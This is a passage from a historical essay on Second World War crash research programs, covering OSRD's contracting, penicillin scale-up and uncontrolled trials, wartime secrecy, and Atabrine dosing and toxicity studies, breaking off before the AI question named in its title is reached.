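# Safety, Secrecy and Speed in State-Directed Crash Programs: Penicillin, Radar, Antimalarials, the Atomic Bomb and the Question of AI

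## What a crash program is, and how the United States ran its wartime research

A crash program is a research and production effort that a government runs under emergency authority, putting speed above cost. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when the United States and its allies brought penicillin, microwave radar, synthetic antimalarial drugs and the atomic bomb into use within about five years. Some current proposals recommend mobilizing artificial intelligence research in the same way. Judging by the earlier programs, what should we expect if a government did so?

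An answer depends on four things about each program: what happened to its safety margins, which testing shortcuts its managers took, what its secrecy protected and harmed, and how its results reached civilians. A safety margin is the gap between the conditions people expect in use and the conditions at which a design, dose or procedure causes harm. A drug that poisons patients at twice the normal dose has a narrower margin than one that poisons them at ten times the dose. Managers take a testing shortcut when, to save time, they skip a test, shorten it or run it on people who cannot freely refuse. Secrecy inside these programs usually took the form of compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information needed for that worker's own task. Civilian diffusion is the spread of a wartime result into ordinary medicine, industry and daily life.

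### An agency without laboratories

Most of the American programs began in one civilian agency. In June 1940, as German armies overran France, Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to let civilian scientists work on weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on June 27, with eight members and Bush as chairman. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also under Bush. OSRD had money from Congress and a mandate to carry inventions past research into engineering development. It also had a medical arm, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR).

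The Manhattan Project, the Army program that took over OSRD's atomic contracts in May 1943, is far more famous than OSRD. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD is often the better precedent. OSRD ran dozens of urgent projects at once for several branches of the armed forces and for allied governments, while the Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer.

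At its first meeting, on July 2, 1940, the committee decided to contract its research out to universities and firms instead of building government laboratories. At the time, the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so this was a radical step. It also saved time, because many scientists could start work where they already were. *Scientists Against Time*, by the agency's official historian (Baxter, 1968; first published in 1946), reports that to find these scientists, one member wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and equipment. By early August the committee had a directory that its users called "the Bible."

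Review of a new project could take less than a week. A section of specialists drafted a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted at its weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision, or approved an urgent request on the spot. The agency then sent a letter of intent, a written commitment that let the contractor start work before signing a contract, often weeks or months before. On August 29, 1940, the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, and Baxter reports that work was well under way on campuses by the start of the September term. Radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began that November, several months before the institute had a final contract.

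OSRD's contracts required a contractor to investigate a stated problem and report by a stated date, but let it choose its own methods. They typically ran for six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would renew them if the work went well. Officials could therefore drop a weak line of research at the next renewal, and didn't have to plan its whole course in advance. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that OSRD paid generous overhead rates of 50 percent to universities and 100 percent to firms, which made it worthwhile for both to lend their best people.

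At CMR, laboratories sent in their own proposals, more than thirty committees of outside medical researchers reviewed them, and CMR usually funded what the reviewers recommended. Peer review on that scale was new to medicine. Many CMR contracts paid for human trials, and Gross and Sampat note that some of the subjects were prisoners and people in institutions, a practice that current rules would not permit. The fast paperwork did not require using these subjects.

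By the end, OSRD had spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $167.5 million in the year that ended in June 1945, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021). Less than 5 percent of the total went to medicine. MIT received 23 percent, nearly all of it for radar, and ten universities together received more than 60 percent. The whole agency cost little more than a quarter of the nearly $2 billion that the Army eventually spent on its bomb program.

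Baxter names manpower as the limiting factor, and money was seldom a constraint. The scarcity of good scientists explains much of what OSRD chose not to pursue. Its leaders mostly put aside basic science during the war and worked with what physicists, chemists and physicians already knew.

### Betting on rival methods

OSRD often paid for several approaches at once when nobody knew which would work. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest deputies, gave the clearest reasoning for this when he had to budget for the atomic program in May 1942. He had five candidate methods for making bomb material: three separated the rare fissile form of uranium from the common form, and two made plutonium, a new element that could be used instead. All five looked about equally promising. Conant expected unforeseen delays to spread their finishing dates by six months or a year, but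 he could not tell which would finish first, so dropping any of them risked dropping the fastest. He estimated that pursuing all five at full speed would cost perhaps $500 million.

Trying several methods at once makes it more likely that at least one will work. If each of five methods has an even chance of working, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. In ordinary times the four redundant efforts would look like waste. Gross and Sampat argue that it is reasonable to err toward spending in a crisis, because too much research wastes some money, while too little may lose the war.

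Officials at the time saw a weakness in this argument. Rival projects draw on the same scientists and scarce materials, so each can slow the others, and their chances of success are then not independent. Baxter records that this was a strong reason to concentrate on one method in the summer of 1942. Conant thought it was one or two months too early to choose, and the committee kept all five methods. It abandoned two the following year, and the other three succeeded. With radar, by contrast, the main task was to improve a working technique once Britain had supplied the key component, a compact microwave generator called the cavity magnetron. OSRD gathered most of that work in a single laboratory.

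### Overlapping stages and skipping tests

Conant's second way to save time was to have the production plants "under design and construction before the pilot plant is finished." A pilot plant is a small working version of a factory, which engineers run to find faults before they build at full size. Baxter called this a "telescoping of stages," and the name has lasted. Telescoping means starting a later stage, such as building a factory, before anyone has shown that the earlier one works.

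Suppose, for example, that a firm needs a 12-month pilot trial before it can trust a new chemical process, and that the full factory takes 24 months to build at $1 million a month. If the firm waits for the trial to finish before building, the factory is ready after 36 months. If it starts building on the day the trial starts, the factory is ready after 24. The trial still runs for its full 12 months, and the firm still learns the result a year before the factory makes anything. If the trial has a one-in-four chance of failing, the firm runs the same chance of having spent $12 million on a factory it can't use, an expected loss of $3 million. In return, it has a three-in-four chance of finishing a year early. If the trial fails, the firm has lost no time compared with waiting for the result.

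Now suppose that the firm keeps the stages in order but cuts the trial from twelve months to three. The factory is ready in 27 months, almost as soon, and the firm spends nothing extra. But a corrosion fault that takes six months to appear will show up only once the factory is running, and the workers or customers will suffer the consequences. A program that telescopes its stages risks its own money, whereas one that cuts testing short puts the risk on people who may never have agreed to it.

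In practice they are hard to tell apart. A manager who has already poured $12 million of concrete has a strong reason to interpret a doubtful trial result favorably. A result may also arrive when the design is too far along to change, in which case the test has been done but is much less useful.

Some wartime builders also skipped tests outright. Baxter illustrates telescoping with the electromagnetic uranium plant in Tennessee, for which nobody built a pilot plant, although six experimental units in California gave the designers some guidance. The plutonium engineers had to plan for output of several grams a day from studies that used half a milligram. So when an account says that a crash program used "telescoping", the reader still has to find out whether the tests took place and whether their results came early enough to change anything.

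### Who owned the results and who could see them

Contracts with private companies raised the problem of patents. NDRC's first contracts included what became known as the short-form clause, which let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own the research it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign. Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, later set out their reasons, which Gross and Sampat quote. NDRC wanted companies to lend their best people, at cost, often for work that was close to their regular business and built on years of their own spending. A company might then be barred from using its own invention while the government licensed it to a competitor.

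After long negotiation, NDRC wrote a second clause, the long form. It gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government an irrevocable, royalty-free license for military and national defense purposes. NDRC tried but failed to obtain a license for all government uses. The short form remained standard in CMR's medical contracts and where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as in the big university laboratories. The atomic contracts began under the long form, but the contractors agreed to convert them retroactively to the short form once a bomb looked possible.

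These clauses affected civilian diffusion because they helped determine who controlled an invention after the war. In the postwar dispute over them, Senator Harley Kilgore and his allies objected that OSRD had given away rights to inventions that taxpayers had funded (Gross and Sampat 2022, *Crisis Innovation*). Whoever owned an invention, the government could forbid its disclosure by placing a secrecy order on the patent application.

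The agency compartmentalized information from the start. Employees of NDRC and its contractors passed a government check, took an oath and signed a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. Even then, they received classified information only if their duties required it. Divisions working on related problems could share members, but they exchanged only the information the work required. CMR was more open. It held meetings of its investigators and circulated progress reports that were not confidential.

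The rule caused problems even within the War Department. In February 1942 Harvey Bundy, the Army's representative on OSRD's advisory council, warned the Secretary of War that important officers in the War Plans Division did not know that certain new inventions existed. One example he gave was airborne search radar, which he said should have changed their plans. Baxter reports this warning, which is in some tension with his praise for the agency's security record. He is harsher about Japan, where the army and navy told civilian scientists so little that they "groped in the dark."

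### The people who wrote the record

Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from the people who ran it. Bush introduced Baxter's book as the agency's "brief official history." Stewart wrote the administrative history, and Conant and Bush both published recollections. As the war ended, Bush was also campaigning for permanent federal funding of science. The economists Gross and Sampat warn that such authors may have had policy agendas, yet they rely on Stewart and Baxter for many details of procedure. The contract figures are more reliable because Gross and Sampat compiled their own data from the agency's files in the National Archives.

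The bias is sometimes visible. Baxter writes that NDRC was free of the jurisdictional disputes usual among new agencies in Washington, but Gross and Sampat report that the Naval Research Laboratory saw NDRC as a competitor and that Bush lobbied other naval offices to get around it. Claims about safety call for even more caution, because participants had strong reason to remember it favorably. Baxter writes that the protective devices in the plutonium plants were a great success and that the workers' health stayed at a high standard, but he gives no exposure figures with that claim.

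## Penicillin: building factories before the process was settled

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in 1928 that a mold on one of his culture dishes had stopped the bacteria around it from growing. He named the active substance penicillin and described it in a paper the next year, but reported no tests on infected animals. The pathologist Howard Florey and his group at Oxford ran those tests and reported in August 1940 that penicillin protected infected mice. By early 1941 they had made enough to treat six patients, but the doses were too small, as Short recounts in *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021).

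The Oxford group's method of growing the mold limited how much penicillin it could make. Norman Heatley, one of its biochemists, grew the mold as a skin on shallow liquid in 400 stackable ceramic vessels that he had designed. Bud (2011) judges in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* that British industry had neither the will nor the skill to scale up this process quickly. In July 1941 Florey and Heatley flew to the United States to look for help.

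### From trays to tanks

A friend at Yale introduced them to Charles Thom, the Department of Agriculture's expert on molds, and Thom sent them to the department's new laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Chemists there had spent a decade growing molds in deep tanks to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. In this method, called deep fermentation, the mold grows throughout the liquid and not just on top, so one tank can replace thousands of trays. But the mold needs oxygen, so engineers have to force air through the tank and stir it hard without letting in stray microbes or tearing the cells apart. In one German experiment from around 1930, submerged mold converted only 19 percent of its sugar to acid in 40 days, while a shallow layer converted 90 percent.

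Andrew Moyer, a chemist at Peoria, soon showed that the laboratory's methods worked for penicillin. The staff fed the mold on corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of corn processing. They searched worldwide for better strains and found the best one on a moldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*.

Florey also met A. N. Richards, the chairman of CMR, the medical arm of OSRD. Richards promised to do what he could to speed production, and that autumn he and Bush began trying to persuade Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to take part. The firms were reluctant because they would have to pay for their own development work and, since penicillin was a known substance, could hope to patent little except manufacturing processes. The Peoria results and the war changed some minds. MIT Technology Review reports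 that ten days after Pearl Harbor, several company heads agreed to pool their efforts with the government and with each other. CMR passed technical information between the firms and negotiated waivers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate.

Pfizer, which had the most experience with submerged molds, built a 7,000-gallon fermenter in the autumn of 1943. By March 1944 it was running 14 fermenters of 9,000 gallons each in a former Brooklyn ice factory, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. That is an 18-fold increase in volume in about half a year. The industry was telescoping, committing itself to factories while yields were still low and chemists disagreed about the structure of the penicillin molecule.

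Private companies carried much of the financial risk. Of 19 companies, 13 built plants entirely at their own expense, four had full government assistance and two combined their own money with federal support, according to figures that Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, takes from a 1958 Federal Trade Commission report. Gross and Sampat count 20 companies in the production program run by the War Production Board, the agency that allocated scarce materials and equipment.

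### Output and price

The table gives American output for several months. The last column uses Baxter's estimate that one patient needed about a million units. A unit is a measure of the drug's power to stop bacteria.

| Period | Output per month (units) | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| May 1943 | about 400 million | 400 |
| May 1944 | 100 billion | 100,000 |
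| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | 650,000 |

Accounts of penicillin output in 1943 disagree. Gross and Sampat, drawing on Baxter, put December's output at 425 million units. But Time's *Science* column reported in June 1944 that May's output of 100 billion units was 250 times that of a year earlier, which implies about 400 million in May 1943. HistoryNet gives a total of 21 billion units for 1943, an average of 1.75 billion a month. Output was rising steeply, so December must have been well above that average, and the 425 million almost certainly belongs to the middle of the year. Short's figure of nine billion units a week by October 1943 is too high, because at that rate the factories would have passed the year's total in less than three weeks.

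Welch (1956), in *Certification of Antibiotics*, reports that manufacturers made about 29 pounds of penicillin in 1943. Pure penicillin contains 1,667 units per milligram, so 29 pounds would hold about 22 billion units, close to HistoryNet's total for that year. Welch calls the material crude, but 29 pounds at the potencies he gives for crude penicillin would have held less than 3 billion units, so his weight must refer to the pure drug. HistoryNet puts output at 1,633 billion units in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945.

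At first the Army paid as much as $20 for 100,000 units of penicillin, or $200 for a million-unit course of treatment. Baxter's figures show the cost of 100,000 units falling below $1 by the end of the war. Welch reports that the Army paid less than two cents for the same amount in late 1955.

### The synthetic alternative

While the firms were learning to grow penicillin, chemists were trying to make it without the mold. Richards had doubted from the start that fermentation would ever be cheap enough. The early product was also impure, and chemists in both countries expected to synthesize penicillin fairly soon. If they had succeeded, a chemical plant could have replaced the tanks.

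Several companies were already working on synthesis when OSRD organized the effort late in 1943. Bush asked three chemists on November 17 to survey the available laboratories, and their recommendations are dated November 19. Swann finds the dates in the surviving letters hard to reconcile and suggests that the chemists may just have pooled what they already knew. OSRD then signed contracts with nine firms and two universities, and the Department of Agriculture also took part. The firms' contracts, which provided no money, were meant to settle patent rights and let the participants exchange results.

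The chemistry was much harder than expected. Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham at Oxford proposed the correct structure late in 1943, built around an unusual four-membered ring, but chemists at Merck could not confirm it. The British and American molds made slightly different penicillins, which added to the confusion. X-ray studies at Oxford settled the structure by January 1945. At the end of that year chemists still had no practical synthesis, and the US government withdrew its support. John Sheehan of MIT completed the first full synthesis in 1957.

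The hope of synthesis may have slowed the building of fermentation plants. Gross and Sampat, citing the historian Peter Neushul, say only that the risk "allegedly" slowed investment. The reasoning is sound enough, since a plant that needs three years of sales to repay its cost is a poor investment if a cheaper synthetic drug may arrive in one. The industry also seems to have taken the prospect seriously. Swann cites letters about penicillin that the heads of several drug companies wrote to Richards in October 1943, some of them proposing terms for joint work on synthesis. As late as April 1944, a trade newspaper ran a headline in which Roger Adams, one of Bush's three advisers, warned that synthesis was not "just around corner."

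But low yields and high costs would have discouraged investors even if nobody had been working on a synthesis. They were also the main reason for attempting one, so their effect on investment is hard to separate from the effect of a possible synthesis. Most of the companies built factories with their own money despite the risk, and output grew 250-fold in the year when interest in synthesis peaked. Merck, Squibb and Pfizer worked on both fermentation and synthesis, so their managers could ask their own chemists how close a synthesis was. The prospect of a synthesis could plausibly have delayed construction in 1942 and early 1943, but none of these accounts measures the delay, and the growth in output makes a long one after that unlikely.

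The rival routes did compete for the drug itself. Chemists needed penicillin to study, and Gross and Sampat list the difficulty of getting enough among the reasons the synthesis failed. The work still helped chemists make modified penicillins later.

### Ten thousand patients and no control group

Because penicillin was scarce, the firms agreed to let CMR organize clinical testing. A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by Chester Keefer, a professor of medicine at Boston University, distributed the drug. The manufacturers gave CMR their output at first and later sold it at cost. Hospitals received it free, and in return their doctors sent the committee a detailed report on each patient.

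Until mid-1943 only 22 specialists took part, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public*. They could use penicillin only for staphylococcal infections and for certain streptococcal and pneumococcal infections that had not responded to sulfonamides, the best antibacterial drugs then available. As supply grew, Keefer admitted more doctors, and his committee eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. It compared the reports to learn which infections responded and what dose they needed, but nobody randomly assigned patients to receive penicillin or something else.

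In April 1943 Champ Lyons, a physician, began treating wounded soldiers with penicillin at Bushnell General Hospital in Utah. Many had broken bones with deep infections that sulfonamides had failed to cure. The results persuaded the Army that penicillin was vital. A second hospital, in New York, treated another 200 soldiers from June, and both hospitals then trained Army doctors to use the drug. British doctors in Cairo had learned from their cases that penicillin given weeks after a wound came too late, so they moved their later trials to hospitals near the front.

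Leaving out a control group was a testing shortcut, but it did little harm because penicillin's effect was so large. If an infection kills 80 percent of patients and doctors give ten of them a useless drug, the chance that eight or more survive is about 1 in 13,000, so a doctor who sees eight recoveries hardly needs a control group. A trial of a drug that cuts deaths from 20 percent to 15 percent, however, would need about 900 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Without a control group, doctors could produce the same apparent benefit just by choosing slightly healthier patients. Keefer's rules also helped, since many of his patients had already failed to improve on the standard treatment, and doctors knew what usually happened to such people.

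Doctors could misjudge even penicillin when they had nothing to compare it with. After a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people in November 1942, doctors gave penicillin to 13 burned survivors. Each received 5,000 units every four hours, or 30,000 a day, along with a sulfonamide. Australian Army doctors in 1944 were using 200,000 units a day. Short concludes that the low dose made it impossible to judge whether the penicillin had worked. Yet Time's *Medicine* column reported in 1944 that the Boston results had impressed American doctors and helped bring about large-scale production.

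The shortcut also did little harm because penicillin has a wide safety margin. Early batches contained only 100 to 200 units per milligram, so about 90 percent of what doctors injected was not penicillin. Patients at Bushnell often had inflamed veins or pain at the injection site, and the impurities varied from batch to batch. Filtering the solution just before use greatly reduced these reactions. The Oxford group had also been lucky that its first crude extracts contained no serious poison and that it tested them on mice. Guinea pigs react badly to penicillin, and a trial on them might have ended the project.

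Ten thousand case reports can miss a rare danger. If a drug kills one patient in 50,000, a series of that size has only an 18 percent chance of including a single death. That risk is acceptable for people who are likely to die without treatment, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug given to healthy people, or for one whose harmful dose is close to its useful dose. This kind of testing would entirely miss harm that takes years to appear.

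### What secrecy kept from Germany

Much of the important information was public before anyone tried to restrict it. Fleming's paper had been in print since 1929. The Oxford group published its results on mice and patients in *The Lancet* early in the war, and papers on penicillin's chemistry in *Nature* in 1942 and 1943. German and Czech chemists had written much of the prewar literature on deep fermentation, and in 1942 Americans translated a textbook on the subject by Konrad Bernhauer, a Prague chemist who had joined the SS.

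The secrecy covered the newer chemistry and the methods of mass production. According to Cozzoli (2025), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, the two governments treated penicillin as a defensive biochemical weapon and kept their research files secret until the end of the war. Clinical results were shared more openly, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published reports on the first several hundred patients in the autumn of 1943.

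German scientists kept up with the open literature. *Zones of inhibition?* (Shama, 2009) describes a German operation that systematically copied and distributed British and American papers, some of them on penicillin. Fleming had sent mold cultures to a German doctor in the 1930s, according to *What's in a Name?*, a history of antibacterial drugs. During the war, when German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in Paris for Fleming's strain, the institute gave them a strain that made no penicillin.

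Germany nevertheless produced very little. The dye works at Hoechst began research in 1942, but by the Normandy landings in June 1944 it could make only enough powder to dust on superficial wounds. Injectable penicillin appeared that October, in tiny amounts. Krejsa MacManus, in *Recycling Penicillin from Urine in Post-War Germany*, partly blames Allied limits on information and materials. She also reports that Gerhard Domagk, who had developed the sulfonamides, advised the government to improve them instead. Bud emphasizes that although Bernhauer learned of the Oxford work, developed his own deep fermentation process and chaired the national penicillin committee, the government gave the project little priority until bombing had made production in Prague impractical.

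Scientists at a yeast and spirits factory in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, had less information than the Germans and worked without German permission, yet they developed their own process during the occupation and sold penicillin in 1946. So Allied secrecy did not prevent a skilled group from making the drug. It probably did slow anyone who wanted to make it in quantity, because so much of the skill required consisted of daily adjustments that no published paper described. Germany began to want large quantities only around the end of 1943, and until then its own priorities had delayed it more than Allied secrecy had.

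Secrecy also kept production methods from the Soviet Union, an ally. Soviet scientists had isolated a penicillin from their own mold, but could make only enough for clinical trials. When Florey visited Moscow early in 1944, he showed doctors how to treat patients and exchanged papers and samples, but revealed no production methods. At about the same time, Cozzoli reports, the British War Office decided to give the Soviets technical details of radar, including how to manufacture it. The Foreign Office was more cautious about penicillin. Gross and Sampat give poor communication between the British and American chemists as another reason the synthesis failed.

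### Rationing under public pressure

Richards and Keefer also tried to keep the American public from learning much about penicillin. Richards thought it cruel to raise hopes for a drug that would go almost entirely to the armed forces, and Keefer blamed sensational stories for increasing demand. The Office of War Information objected that informed citizens would support the war more readily. By the summer of 1943 the newspapers had made penicillin famous anyway. One headline read "7 Hours to Live - Scarcest Drug Rushed to Baby." Some papers printed instructions for growing the mold in a kitchen.

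People wrote to President Roosevelt asking for penicillin. A Baltimore woman whose husband was ill reminded him in November 1943 that she had given the country two sons. Keefer's committee decided such requests by disease. It refused Marie Barker, a 19-year-old with a heart infection, because there was no clinical evidence that penicillin would help, and she died. The rule kept a scarce drug for patients it was known to help, but the committee therefore learned little about the diseases it excluded.

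The War Production Board took over allocation in July 1943 and divided the supply among the Army, the Navy, the Public Health Service and OSRD's researchers. It relaxed the rules as output grew, allowing limited sales through hospitals in May 1944 and ordinary sale in March 1945. Time reported that about 2,000 hospitals were distributing penicillin to civilians by July 1944. Supply therefore met civilian demand more than a year later than 1943, the date Gross and Sampat give.

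### Testing every batch

In September 1943, as production sped up, the armed forces and the War Production Board asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to check every lot of penicillin. Six technicians, using equipment they had built by hand, measured each lot's potency, acidity and moisture and tested it for live microbes, poisons and substances that cause fever before accepting or rejecting it. These checks reduced the risk that a factory using an unfamiliar process would injure the people it supplied.

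Congress made the arrangement permanent on July 6, 1945, four months after the drug went on general sale. Manufacturers now had to send samples of every batch to the FDA and obtain a certificate before shipping it across state lines. They also had to submit clinical evidence that any new penicillin product was safe and effective. Manufacturers' fees paid for the program. Over about ten years the FDA examined 150,000 batches of penicillin and other antibiotics, and more than 1,000 failed or were withdrawn by their makers. Welch, who ran the program and so was not a neutral judge of it, puts the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per daily dose.

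Penicillin spread abroad more slowly. The main barrier after the war was a lack of the same kind of factory experience that wartime secrecy had protected. The United Nations relief agency offered production plants to Italy and several eastern European countries, but the equipment was already out of date. In January 1949 the United States stopped exports to the Soviet bloc of an extraction machine that made purer penicillin. British manufacturers could buy what they needed. Glaxo paid Merck about half a million pounds in the decade to 1956 for unpatented practical knowledge of deep fermentation.

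At home, cheap penicillin created a problem that Keefer's case reports could not have measured. Some staphylococci make penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys the drug. Each course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply and spread to other patients. Within a few years of general release, hospital doctors were finding staphylococci that penicillin no longer controlled. Batch tests could not help, because the drug itself was good. Use kept growing, and in 1954 manufacturers produced about 490,000 pounds of antibiotics just for animal feed. At the end of the 1950s Beecham, a British company, developed partly synthetic penicillins, and chemists later made versions that withstood the enzyme.

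## Atabrine and DDT: malaria measures issued before their effects were known

Atabrine was the Allied armies' main antimalarial drug. Unlike penicillin, it was given to healthy soldiers for months at a time. When the US Army began to depend on it, nobody knew how wide its safety margin was.

The Army had few alternatives. Quinine, the standard drug, comes from the bark of the cinchona tree, and Java produced about 95 percent of the world's supply. Japan seized the island in March 1942, as *Origins and implications of neglect of G6PD deficiency and primaquine toxicity* recounts. Officials started cinchona plantations in Latin America, but the trees grew too slowly to help during the war. In October 1942 a board of Army officers heard that the U.S. quinine supply would probably run out by the end of 1943. The board decided to use Atabrine as widely as possible, according to the U.S. Army Medical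 Department's *Preventive Medicine in World War II* (1963).

Malaria killed few American soldiers, but it disabled whole divisions. *Military Malaria Control in the Field* (1944), a US government manual, estimates that 85 percent of the American force on Bataan caught it. In the South Pacific units that had seen the most combat, malaria caused over five times as many casualties as battle. *Post-Infection Symptoms in U.S. Soldiers with Malaria During the Second World War* (Shanks, 2026) counts more than 100,000 American cases in the South and Southwest Pacific in 1943 alone. A division withdrawn from New Guinea or the Solomon Islands could not be used for at least six months. Planners estimated that they needed three divisions, and possibly five, to keep one in contact with the enemy.

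### A drug without a settled dose

German chemists had developed Atabrine in the early 1930s. It kills the malaria parasites in the blood that cause fever, so an infected soldier can stay on duty, but it does not prevent infection. The two most important parasites in the Pacific were *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the form of malaria most likely to kill, and *Plasmodium vivax*, which is milder but leaves dormant parasites in the liver. Atabrine does not kill these dormant parasites, and they can bring the fever back months later. *Elimination Therapy for the Endemic Malarias* gives the example of the Americal Division, which had 1.7 malaria attacks per man per year while taking Atabrine on Guadalcanal. After the division moved to Fiji, which has no malaria mosquitoes, the rate rose to a peak of 3.7.

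In June 1941 the Army recommended 0.2 grams of Atabrine twice a week. Its doctors knew little about how the body absorbed or excreted the drug, or whether taking it for months would cause lasting injury. Until then only German manufacturers had carried out the whole synthesis. When American firms took over, their tablets upset so many stomachs that doctors suspected impurities. A National Research Council committee compared the two products and reported on October 3, 1942, that they did not differ significantly, so the stomach trouble came from the drug itself.

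The board chose Atabrine about two weeks later, but the conference that organized a thorough study of the drug's behavior in the body did not meet until November 2. The Army was telescoping research and use, and its soldiers bore the risk. It kept quinine as a fallback because Atabrine might prove toxic. Planners at first assumed that 25 percent of the men on preventive tablets would need quinine instead. They cut the figure to 15 percent in December 1943 and to 3 percent in May 1944, by which time they expected the Army's quinine to last until early 1947.

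### Finding the dose

To set a sounder dose, doctors needed to know how much Atabrine stayed in the blood. Bernard Brodie, a biochemist, and James Shannon, a physician, devised an assay that measured the drug in plasma, the liquid part of the blood. In 1943 a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky, under Shannon's general supervision, used the assay on 250 soldiers. One group of 100 took 0.4 grams a week and another took 0.6 grams. A smaller group spent weeks in a room that imitated the jungle, but the heat and humidity made no difference to their plasma levels.

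The Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Investigation of the Effects of Activity and Environment on Atabrine Therapy* (1943) reduces the results to two numbers. Each gram of Atabrine raised the average plasma level by 23.2 micrograms per liter, and the body removed about 10 percent of the level each day. If *L* is the level just before today's dose and *D* is the dose in grams, the level just before tomorrow's dose is:

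*L*′ = 0.9 × (*L* + 23.2 × *D*)

If a soldier with no Atabrine in his body starts taking one 0.1-gram tablet a day, each tablet raises his drug level by 2.3 micrograms per liter. His body removes 10 percent of the drug each day, which is a small amount at first, so the level climbs quickly. The amount removed grows as the level rises, until at about 20.9 micrograms per liter it equals the amount added and the level stops rising. The table compares him with a soldier who takes two tablets a day for the first week and one a day after that.

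| End of week | One tablet daily (micrograms per liter) | Two tablets daily for a week, then one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 21.0 |

Without a loading dose of seven extra tablets, a man who starts Atabrine on the day he lands has only about half his eventual level of the drug after a week of mosquito bites. The loading dose saves him about a month. It would be pointless for a drug that the body cleared almost entirely within a day, because the first tablet would already produce almost the full level.

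The Fort Knox team recommended this schedule, with the double dose in the week before troops entered a malarial area. Coatney (1962) treats Shannon's loading dose as the high point of American research on Atabrine and links it to renewed confidence in the drug. But the team did not know what plasma level protected a man, only that some men on 0.4 grams a week had still fallen ill. More than a year after the Army had made Atabrine its main antimalarial, the team asked for field studies to find the minimum protective level and for a controlled field study of toxicity.

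The early Atabrine dose was too low. The Army raised it from 0.4 grams a week to 0.6 in August 1943, though it still allowed 0.4 in some areas, and then to 0.7 in July 1944. New Zealand troops started on 0.6 grams, cut the dose to 0.4 when they reached Guadalcanal because that was the custom there, and went back to 0.6 in January 1944, according to NZETC's *War Surgery and Medicine*. White (2013), in *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations in Antimalarial Dose Optimization*, finds that doctors also first used seven of the twelve antimalarials current in 2013 at doses too low for some or all patients.

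### Infecting volunteers at Cairns

Australia tested the Atabrine dose by infecting people with malaria. The Australian Army's *The Battle For Milne Bay and Army's World Leading Fight Against Malaria* (2023) reports that in December 1942 Ted Ford, an army malariologist, warned General Thomas Blamey, the Australian commander, that he would soon have no army left to command unless malaria control got the highest priority. According to the same account, Blamey responded by setting up a research unit at Cairns, Queensland, in June 1943. The physician Neil Fairley directed its work.

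The unit flew mosquito pupae in from New Guinea and let the adult insects feed on infected soldiers and then bite healthy volunteers. The volunteers took Atabrine under conditions that imitated a campaign, including extreme temperatures. One 0.1-gram tablet a day kept vivax malaria from causing symptoms and cured infections with most New Guinea strains of falciparum. Quinine, the drug for which Atabrine was an emergency substitute, failed to suppress falciparum at about 0.65 grams a day. Because the researchers knew when each man had been bitten and could watch him take his tablets, they could tell whether the drug had failed or the man had missed a dose, which field doctors could seldom do.

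Fairley recruited volunteers by visiting army units and explaining the dangers himself. The Australian Dictionary of Biography reports that the unit infected several hundred people without a death. But *guinea pigs*, a critical account of the experiments, reports that late in 1944 recruiters told soldiers that Allied troops were "dying like flies" from malaria, although infections had already fallen sharply. It also reports that volunteers were still arriving six months after the war ended. A soldier who volunteers because of a false claim has not given proper consent, and by then the emergency could no longer excuse recruiting without it.

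American doctors ran a smaller comparison in New Guinea in the spring of 1943, testing the drug sulfamerazine against Atabrine and leaving 51 men without any antimalarial as a control group. Falciparum malaria developed in 22 percent of the untreated men, 3 percent of those on sulfamerazine and none of the 107 on Atabrine. Thirty-three of the Atabrine group later developed vivax malaria, but only after they stopped taking the tablets. This was much stronger evidence than the uncontrolled case reports on penicillin, though the doctors obtained it by leaving soldiers unprotected.

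### How often Atabrine caused psychosis

Doctors had reported since the 1930s that Atabrine sometimes caused delirium and other mental disturbances. Severe malaria can cause the same symptoms, so they found it hard to tell whether the drug or the disease was responsible. The most serious reaction was psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that may involve delusions or hallucinations.

Two wartime series give a rate of psychosis among malaria patients treated with Atabrine, who took larger doses than healthy soldiers did. At one army hospital, doctors counted 35 toxic psychoses among 7,064 patients, or about 5 per 1,000. *The Toxicity of Atabrine to the Central Nervous System*, published in May 1946, describes 28 cases on one island, where fewer than 2 patients per 1,000 became psychotic. Doctors there often used heavy doses, but many patients received a milder course of 0.3 grams a day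 for seven days, and only two of the cases followed it. When one hospital gave up very heavy doses, psychosis became rare again.

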